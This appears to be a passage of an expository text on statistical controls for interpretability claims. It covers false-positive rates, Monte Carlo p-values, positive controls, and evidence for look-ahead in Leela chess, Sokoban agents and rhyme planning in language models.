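Suppose a researcher probes ten tokens in each of six layers and reports search if any of the 60 probes passes at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Probes at neighbouring layers and tokens are correlated, so the actual rate would be somewhat lower, but the researcher has to run the probes on controls to find it.

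The simplest remedy is to compare the highest of the 60 scores in the network under study with the highest in each control. Each network then has the same opportunity for a site to score high by chance, no matter how strongly the probes overlap.

### A separate rate for each type of control

An overall rate depends on the mix of controls. The table shows what one detector's results might look like, with invented numbers.

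| Networks | Number tested | Reports of search | Rate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80 | 0 | 0% | At most 3.7% |
| Local rule | 20 | 1 | 5% | At most 21.6% |
| Memorized prompts | 20 | 8 | 40% | At most 61% |
| All controls | 120 | 9 | 7.5% | Not meaningful |
| Searching | 20 | 18 | 90% | At least 72% |

The detector gives false positives on two in five memorizing networks, but the overall rate of 7.5% doesn't show this. Adding more untrained networks would lower the overall rate further.

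Each type's false-positive rate applies only to networks built and trained like its controls. If twenty memorizing networks differ only in their random starting weights, their rate covers a single architecture, graph and training set. A researcher who wants a more general rate should vary these too. Mislabelled controls also distort each rate, as calculated earlier, so the report should state how the researcher checked the controls of each type.

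### Comparing a score with the controls

Many methods produce a score rather than a yes or a no. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the score of the network under study with the scores of *B* control networks:

*p* = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

This is a Monte Carlo *p*-value, calculated from random draws rather than a theoretical distribution. The added ones count the network under study as one more draw. If it is just another control, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of coming first among 21 networks is 1 in 21.

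The smallest possible *p* is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 controls, and 1/101, or 0.0099, with 100. If two controls match or beat the network's score, *p* is 0.14 with 20 controls and 0.030 with 100. The test is valid for any number of controls, but having few limits how strong the result can be. Correcting for 60 separate tests by dividing the 5% threshold by 60 would require at least 1,199 controls, while the highest-score comparison requires 19.

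The *p*-value applies only to the type of control that the researcher chose. A probe for the second node on the two-arm graph might score higher on the network under study than on any of 100 untrained networks, giving *p* = 0.0099. If 12 of 20 memorizing networks score at least as high, the same probe score gives *p* = 0.62 against them. The first result shows that the network differs from an untrained one, which almost everyone would have expected.

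*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break networks' activations into many separate features, then scored how well automatically written explanations predicted when each feature was active. A trained network given random numbers in place of its input scored near chance, so the method passed that control. But networks with randomized weights scored about as well as the trained network did on its normal input.

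*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other controls that take little compute, such as randomizing one block of layers, rotating the activations at one layer, or shuffling the labels. Randomizing a single block tests whether that block's learned weights matter, but none of these controls replaces a trained one.

Random directions can also serve as negative controls within one network. Reblitz-Richardson cites an experiment in which pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a "harmfulness" direction flipped 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. A later test compared that direction with 20 random directions of equal length. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while the 95th percentile for the random directions was 61% or 83%, depending on the length. Without such a comparison, the original 23% was weak evidence that the direction mattered.

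Researchers can also use controls to choose a threshold, for instance by setting it at the highest score among 20 controls. None of those 20 can then exceed the threshold, so their false-positive rate is zero regardless of how well the detector works. Researchers therefore need to measure the rate on controls they did not use to choose the threshold.

### Matching on accuracy

A fake detector that reports search whenever more than 90% of the answers are right would produce no false positives on untrained networks or on networks that guess between two neighbours. On networks that have memorized their prompts, its false-positive rate would be 100%.

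The controls should therefore answer about as accurately as the searching networks on the prompts used with the detector. One way is to keep only the prompts that both networks answer correctly. This filter can introduce its own bias, as it did for distant-edge patches on the coin-toss control, so it is best to report results with and without it.

Matching also works at low accuracy. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) studied networks that learned addition modulo 113 and later lost much of their accuracy. They trained linear decoders, a kind of probe, to read the answer from the activations, and tested the decoders on unseen sums. The table gives the range over five training runs.

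| State of the network | Decoder accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.04–0.23% |
| Memorizing | 0.02–1.12% |
| Generalizing | 99.4–100% |
| After the collapse | 98.2–100% |

The memorizing and collapsed networks both answered unseen sums poorly (guessing gives 0.88% accuracy), but the decoders succeeded only on the collapsed ones. Their success therefore depended on something other than the network's accuracy.

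This is one of the cleanest published comparisons with memorizing networks, but it is an easy test for the decoders because the memorizing networks had no stored answers for the unseen sums, so there was little to decode. The result might have been different on sums that the networks had memorized but the decoder had not seen. With only five memorizing networks, a false-positive rate of up to 45% remains possible.

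The same paper describes a method that a lookup table can fool completely. Researchers often test whether a network has learned modular addition by keeping only the wave-like patterns in its activations that depend on the sum. Janati and colleagues prove that keeping the full set of these patterns amounts to averaging over all inputs with the same sum:

filtered value at (*a*, *b*) = average of the values at (*a* + *t*, *b* − *t*), for *t* from 0 to 112

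Suppose a table gives the right answer for its training examples and zeros for everything else. The filter's averaging gives every input a share of the right answer from any training example with the same sum. If each possible sum appears at least once in training, the filtered table is 100% accurate on all inputs, because the filter supplies the answers missing from the table.

### Calibrating with positive controls

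A method that never reports search has a false-positive rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside the method's sensitivity, measured with the same rule.

Reblitz-Richardson describes a measurement that failed such a calibration. It scored how far a direction in a language model's activations lies within a three-dimensional subspace linked to moral content. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse a request, directions known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score at that token is therefore not evidence that a direction is unrelated to morality, because the measurement would also miss directions that are related to it.

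This happened because activations at this token effectively vary in only 14.7 dimensions. A random direction in a space that small overlaps with any three-dimensional subspace by about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, which is as much as the moral directions overlapped. On graphs, a probe could fail similarly at a token where even a searching network does not keep the later nodes. The probe would produce no false positives on any control, and the researcher might conclude that it is specific when it cannot detect search at that token at all.

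Reblitz-Richardson also recommends calculating in advance whether a planned experiment could detect the effect. In one case, saved data showed that no feasible number of further examples would have settled the question, because the outcome was already at its ceiling. The evidence for these recommendations is limited because it comes from one research programme, which documented six kinds of failure, each on only one or two of four models.

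*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* likewise required a positive control before accepting a negative result. For the control to pass, training on pairs of better and worse answers had to change the networks by more than the normal spread between runs of another training method. The change was about six times that spread, so the measurement was sensitive enough. The planned comparison still failed to separate the effect from run-to-run noise, and because the control had passed, the paper could report this as a real negative result.

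Positive controls for search can be networks that learned to search or networks built to use a known algorithm. *InterpBench* (2024) offers a way to build the second kind, using a training method that makes a transformer's internal steps follow a chosen algorithm and prevents the other components from affecting the output. The benchmark doesn't focus on pathfinding, but the same method might produce a network that works backwards from the goal. Such networks may be tidier than ordinary trained ones, so a detector that finds search in them could still miss it in a messier network. A good set of positive controls should include both kinds.

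### Null, positive and consequence acceptance rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* proposes three rates for any test that accepts or rejects scientific claims:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of known worthless candidates that the test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out known worthless ones, that also pass an independent test of something the claim implies.

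For search detection, the first is the false-positive rate and the second is the sensitivity. The third would require a further experiment on each network the detector flags. For example, if a probe detects search, the researcher could then run an interchange intervention on a new graph.

The paper's experiments on neural networks show why all three are useful. One test accepted a proposed mapping between two language models if the mapping predicted new activations well or if the two sets of activations were similar overall. It accepted 12 of 20 false mappings because the similarity score does not depend on the mapping. A second test, which used the mapping to carry a change from one model to the other, rejected all 20 false mappings and accepted the genuine mapping in all four settings.

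Another test assigned a meaning to a feature if it was unusually active before a certain word. This test rejected all 16 worthless features, a null acceptance rate of zero, but that did not establish that the interpretations it accepted were right. When the researchers removed 405 accepted features one at a time, only 45% had the expected effect on predictions of the associated word, compared with 0.5% of similarly active features chosen for other words.

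Part of the shortfall could be due to the removal experiment. The researchers checked it with directions that should affect the chosen word, and these positive controls validated it in only two of the four settings. In those two, it detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the accepted features, so low sensitivity probably does not explain most of the gap. The researchers note that they chose a limited set of worthless candidates, and that a low null acceptance rate does not guarantee that the test would reject others.

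### How far to trust a positive report

The false-positive rate is not the chance that a particular report of search is wrong. That chance also depends on how common search is among the networks tested:

share of reports that are right = (*s* × sensitivity) / (*s* × sensitivity + (1 − *s*) × false-positive rate)

Here *s* is the share of networks that search. Suppose 20 of 100 networks search and the detector's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 18 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4 of the other 80, and 18 of the 22 flagged networks (82%) search. If the false-positive rate is 30%, it flags 24 of the other 80, and only 18 of the 42 flagged networks (43%) search.

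If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 controls, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 13.9%. At that rate, 62% of its reports of search would be right, compared with 100% if the rate were zero. The biggest difficulty in practice is that nobody knows *s*, the share of trained networks that search. Researchers should therefore give the percentage of correct reports for several plausible values of *s*.

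The share of positive reports that are wrong, 18% and 57% in the two cases, is related to the false discovery rate, which some methods control directly. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares each feature with a synthetic imitation, called a knockoff, to decide which features are related to a task. The paper describes its guarantee as at most 10% false positives among 129 discoveries, or about 13 features. Strictly, this kind of guarantee limits the average over many repetitions, so the share of false positives in any single set of discoveries can be higher. It also applies to features within one network, so it does not show how often a method would report search in a lookup network.

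### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have scored a panel of memorizing pathfinding networks with probes, causal tests and circuit methods. Existing measurements each cover part of the problem.

| Study | Networks without the claimed mechanism | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* | One untrained pathfinding network | Path merging reported on 10 of 2,000 prompts | No trained control |
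| Cheng and Zhang | Three pathfinding networks that rely on local cues | Some search-like structure in one | They may search a little |
| Janati and colleagues | Five memorizing arithmetic networks | Decoders at chance on unseen sums | Not tested on memorized sums |
| Habibi and colleagues | One network trained without schemas | Passed 59% of checks, against 76% for the other network | One network of each kind |
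| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | 100 randomized networks for each probing task | Sentiment probes did no better on the trained network | No trained control |

Studies of circuit methods have also counted false positives, but in a different unit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three methods on 16 InterpBench networks whose true circuits are known. The methods added an average of 0.44, 0.54 and 0.85 spurious connections per network. An average of 0.44 could mean one spurious connection in nearly half the networks or several in a few, and in either case it doesn't show how often a method misidentifies a lookup circuit as a search. Missed true connections made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors.

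In the two-hop experiments of Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues, the middle entity became readable from the activations before the network could reliably use it. These experiments come closest to testing different methods on the same memorizing network. A detector based on reading activations would probably have indicated multi-step reasoning at that stage, and one based on causal tests might not have. But it is uncertain whether checkpoints from that stage count as negative controls.

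A panel of 236 small networks could fill the gap. It would contain 59 networks that search and 59 for each of three types of control (lookup on a fixed graph, memorized prompts and a local rule). A method that made no errors on the panel would have a false-positive rate of at most 5% for each type of control and a sensitivity of at least 95%, with 95% confidence in each bound.

Running every method on the same networks would also show whether the methods' errors overlap. Suppose a probe and a patching test each falsely detect search in 20% of memorizing networks, and a researcher reports search only when both agree. The combined false-positive rate is 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if both methods fail on the same networks.

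## What the controls say about chess and language models

A panel of small pathfinding networks would show how often each method raises false alarms, but only on networks of that kind. The best-known claims of internal look-ahead concern networks that play chess or write text, and researchers have no matching network that they know never looks ahead. They have instead used comparisons such as a weaker network, random weights or the raw input, each of which rules out only some false alarms.

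### The weaker network in the chess experiments

Jenner and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The full engine adds an external search, but they used the network alone, so any look-ahead had to happen inside it.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead should hold some information about h4 before it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers altered one detail of each position so that the best move no longer worked. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in this puzzle) lowered the log odds of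 the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

The weaker network, which has 390,000 parameters, helped select the puzzles and the altered positions. The researchers dropped any puzzle in which it gave more than a 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. An alteration had to push Leela's probability for the best move below 10% while lowering the weaker network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. The 0.2 limit excluded obvious changes, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands.

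This selection controls only for shortcuts simple enough for the weaker network to have learned. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could have stored a pattern such as "give up the knight if the rook can then mate on the h-file". Its answer would then depend on h4 even though it had not followed a line of play, just as a memorizing network's answer can depend on a distant edge. The researchers used the weaker network to choose inputs and did not check whether their methods reported look-ahead in it, so it was not a negative control in the usual sense.

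*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests a probe on Leela and on a randomly initialized copy. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe predicted where the third move lands with 92% accuracy on Leela and 15% on the copy. The probe therefore wasn't working out the move from the board by itself. But the copy cannot play chess, so the comparison doesn't show what the probe would find in a strong network that relied on patterns rather than search.

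The selection also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the reply usually captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ, so the headline numbers mostly measure look-ahead through sacrifices.

### Longer and parallel lines

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along a single line of play and did not claim that Leela compares several lines, which search would require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether it does, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. Search would produce this result, but so could a network with two stored patterns, since removing the trigger for one pattern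 would leave the other to decide the move.

Cruz also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves in the activations. The probe's accuracy for the seventh was low but above its accuracy on a random network. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues had found an attention head that carried information from the third move's square back to the first's. Cruz found that this head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves went to different squares, no head had a strong effect, so a detector based on that head would provide little information about those puzzles.

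*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke a newer Leela network into sparse features and traced which ones influenced each candidate move. Different moves had largely separate pathways. This is consistent with parallel search, but also with the architecture, which computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. A network that scored every move by a local rule could have separate pathways too.

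### Positions where Leela finds the move and rejects it

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output step to its intermediate layers to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final layer did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them.

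The tests gave results similar to those on solved puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. These results could mean that the tests respond to something other than the calculation that chooses the move. The path-merging method raised the same doubt when it indicated merging in a network that was guessing. Sandmann and colleagues argue instead that look-ahead works in these positions but later layers override it. Some direct evidence comes from the puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the right move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. In 29.9% of them, the right move no longer ranked first after a single attention link from the third move's square to the first move's square was cut.

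The late layers tended to favour safer moves, whereas 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions did much worse on the general puzzle set, but with the original push the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before. The push therefore seems to encourage attacking moves in general, which suits puzzles, and the 71.7% doesn't measure how often the network returned to a solution it had already calculated.

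If the override account is right, wrong answers are poor evidence that a network doesn't look ahead. A researcher who chose a network as a negative control because it failed on these positions would have chosen one that looks ahead.

### Sokoban and the raw board

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested whether a recurrent network plans in Sokoban, a game in which one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The researchers probed the network for the direction in which a box would next leave each square, watched how these predicted moves developed into a plan, and then altered the plan to see whether the network's behaviour changed accordingly.

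The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board, but for the smallest probes this comparison favors the network. On the raw board, these probes receive only the contents of one square. The activations at that square already combine information from other squares, as they would in any network of this design, even one that doesn't plan. The raw-board baseline therefore shows that the network has gathered useful information, but an untrained copy would be a better test of whether it learned to.

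The interventions are stronger evidence. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that, in a similar network, changing the predicted direction of a box changed its actual movement as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if any of the three alternative directions counted. Probes for the player's own direction were also fairly accurate (an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100, versus 86.4 for boxes), but changing that prediction worked only 7.1% of the time.

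The same paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The researchers could not find a value attached to each competing plan, and the levels where extra thinking time helped most were not the ones where a standard search algorithm has to examine the most positions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. Some of the network's channels hold the planned moves, and its weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps. Stronger paths suppress weaker ones. Under the working definition this is search, because the network extends and compares candidate paths. The earlier paper's definition also required the network to predict each plan's outcome and choose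 the plan with the highest value, so the two conclusions differ partly because they use different definitions of search.

Taufeeque and colleagues used other channels in the same network as a control. Clearing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers, they also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other training runs.

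### Rhyme planning in language models

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyming word before it starts the second line, or only when it reaches the end. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the word before starting the line. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the whole second line.

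*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into two criteria for planning. An internal feature must promote a specific later word, and suppressing the feature early must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word. A feature that matters only just before the later word appears counts as improvisation. The paper labels a case "can't say" if the word is already in the prompt or if suppression produces nonsense.

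By these criteria, the small open model Gemma-2-2B improvised when it completed the same couplet with "habit", because its "habit" features had no effect until the last word. On programming tasks it sometimes planned. While writing code to sort a list by its second element, it put a comma after the list's name because a feature was already promoting the "1" that would later select that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead. The earliest such feature was in the first layer, at the word "sorted", after very little computation, so it may encode a common association between sorting and the number 1 rather than a plan for this program. Suppressing random features at the same place would help show how much of the effect is specific to this feature.

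Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also require more evidence of planning than a probe's ability to read a future word. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but this task needs no planning. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only if the model is going to say "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", following a local rule that is usually right in English. Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

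Features for "accountant" helped cause the correct choice of "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made it more likely in sentences that models had got wrong, but multiplying random features did not help. Multiplying the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the mechanism begins to form before a model can use it reliably.

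The result was weaker for couplets. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models prepare a rhyme in advance but seldom use it to shape the rest of the line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines ending in, for example, "-ing" and "-ight", and added it to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. The second line then tended to end in "-ight". To test whether the whole second line led to that rhyme, they deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model fill in that word again. In every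 model, the original rhyme returned more often than chance, estimated from how often the same rhyme appeared in lines written for other rhymes.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested whether activations at the line break encode a plan for the coming rhyme in four language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no sign of one. The most direct test used Gemma 2 2B and pairs of poems that differed only in the word that set the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from the other poem switched the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The test could have detected a true switch rate of about 1.4%.

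### Why the rhyme studies disagree

| Study | Place of the main intervention | Evidence required for planning | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Any earlier word | A feature for the exact later word changes the words before it | None in Gemma-2-2B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The changed line suits the new rhyme better | Early choice of rhyme, little preparation for it |
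| Maar and colleagues | Mainly the last word of the first line | The second line leads to the rhyme without the first | Above chance in all 23 models |
| Jacopin | Line break | The final rhyme changes | None detected |

Much of the disagreement comes from where the intervention is made. Changing the activations of the first line's last word to indicate "-ight" is like patching the goal on a graph. A model that improvises could produce the new rhyme by attending to those activations when it reaches the end of the second line, so the rhyme alone is not evidence of planning. The line break is a better place to test because a change there leaves the rhyming word as it was. Maar and colleagues found that intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of their models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This fits Ma and Rui's results for the latter.

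A test at the line break can miss a plan. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information passes directly from the first line's last word to the second line. Jacopin's result therefore counts against a plan stored at the line break, but not against planning altogether. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

The criteria also differ in what they count as a plan. Nainani and colleagues looked for a feature that promotes one exact word, but a model's plan might at first specify only a sound. Hanna and Ameisen found separate features for the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme. Gemma-2-2B's circuit for "habit" also contained features for sounds, which would fail the exact-word criterion even if they influenced the whole line.

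Maar and colleagues' fill-in test allows for this, but it could produce false positives. First lines ending in "night" and "light" may lead to second lines about darkness and stars, which make "bright" a likely ending even without planning. Steering reduces this problem because the first line's text stays the same. But the added direction comes from the activations of words like "night" and "light", so it may encode their topics as well as their sound.

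Jacopin's controls revealed a different false positive. When a prompt ends just before the rhyming word, injecting a feature for a new rhyme works almost only at the final token. Random features also had their largest effects there in 25 of 30 trials, so the location reflects the final token's closeness to the output rather than a planning site. In two of the three setups tested this way, the real feature's effect was at least a hundred times larger than any random feature's, which supports the claim that the feature itself mattered.

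None of these studies tested a trained model that rhymes well but is known to improvise. A researcher could build one with a version of the coin-toss control. A program without access to the first lines would write second lines that lack a last word, then fill each gap with a random word that rhymes with the first line. A small model trained from scratch on these couplets would learn to rhyme, but the earlier words in the second line would contain no information about its ending, so training would never reward planning for it. Steering the last word of the first line should still change this model's rhyme, and the fill-in test should stay at chance. If the fill-in test didn't stay at chance, it would be faulty.

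### What carries over from small graphs

Some findings from small controls apply to networks of any size because they concern the logic of the test. For example, patching the goal changes the answer in any network that uses the goal, including a lookup network. If a method gives a false positive for search in a lookup network for a reason like this, anyone applying it to a chess network has to explain why the same thing isn't happening there.

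A good result on small controls is harder to generalize to large networks. A method that raises no false alarms on small lookup tables might still raise them on a large network, because no small control contains the thousands of overlapping heuristics that a large network can have.

The rates can depend heavily on how researchers make the controls. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured a similar dependence in language models trained to have a hidden quirk, such as a preference for Italian food. They built 61 models from two base models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried to discover the quirks with four interpretability tools.

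The results varied widely with the training method, the base model, the quirk and the source of the training data. One tool was a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. No ranking of the training methods held across all quirks and base models. For one quirk, the researchers repeated training with the data in a different order, which made little difference.

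These figures measure sensitivity, or how often tools find something that is there, so they apply to false positives only by analogy. The models were also small, and the quirks were unrelated to search. Still, there is no obvious reason why false-positive rates should vary less than sensitivity.

If results depend on the recipe, a large set of controls can be much less informative than its size suggests. The upper bound of 5% for 59 controls without an alarm assumes that the controls are independent. If they come from three recipes, and networks from the same recipe always give the same result, there are really only three independent controls. The upper bound is then 63%. (This is an illustration of the extreme case.)

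Large networks also make it harder to decide what the rate should count. On small graphs, a researcher can often label a whole network as searching or not searching. But Leela's look-ahead depends on the type of puzzle, and by Nainani and colleagues' criteria, Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvising within a single program. For such networks, each case should be one network on one input, and the useful rate is the share of non-searching cases in which a method reports search. Researchers currently have no independent way to label those cases.

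Controls more similar to the network being tested would help. For chess, a researcher could train a network with Leela's architecture on the same positions to output the capture that wins the most valuable piece. A few lines of code can compute that answer without considering the opponent's reply. Running the chess probe and the patching test on this network would show whether they give a positive result for look-ahead in a trained network of the same size when the task requires none. The network would be a much weaker player than Leela, so it could not show how the tests behave on a network that has learned as many patterns as a grandmaster.
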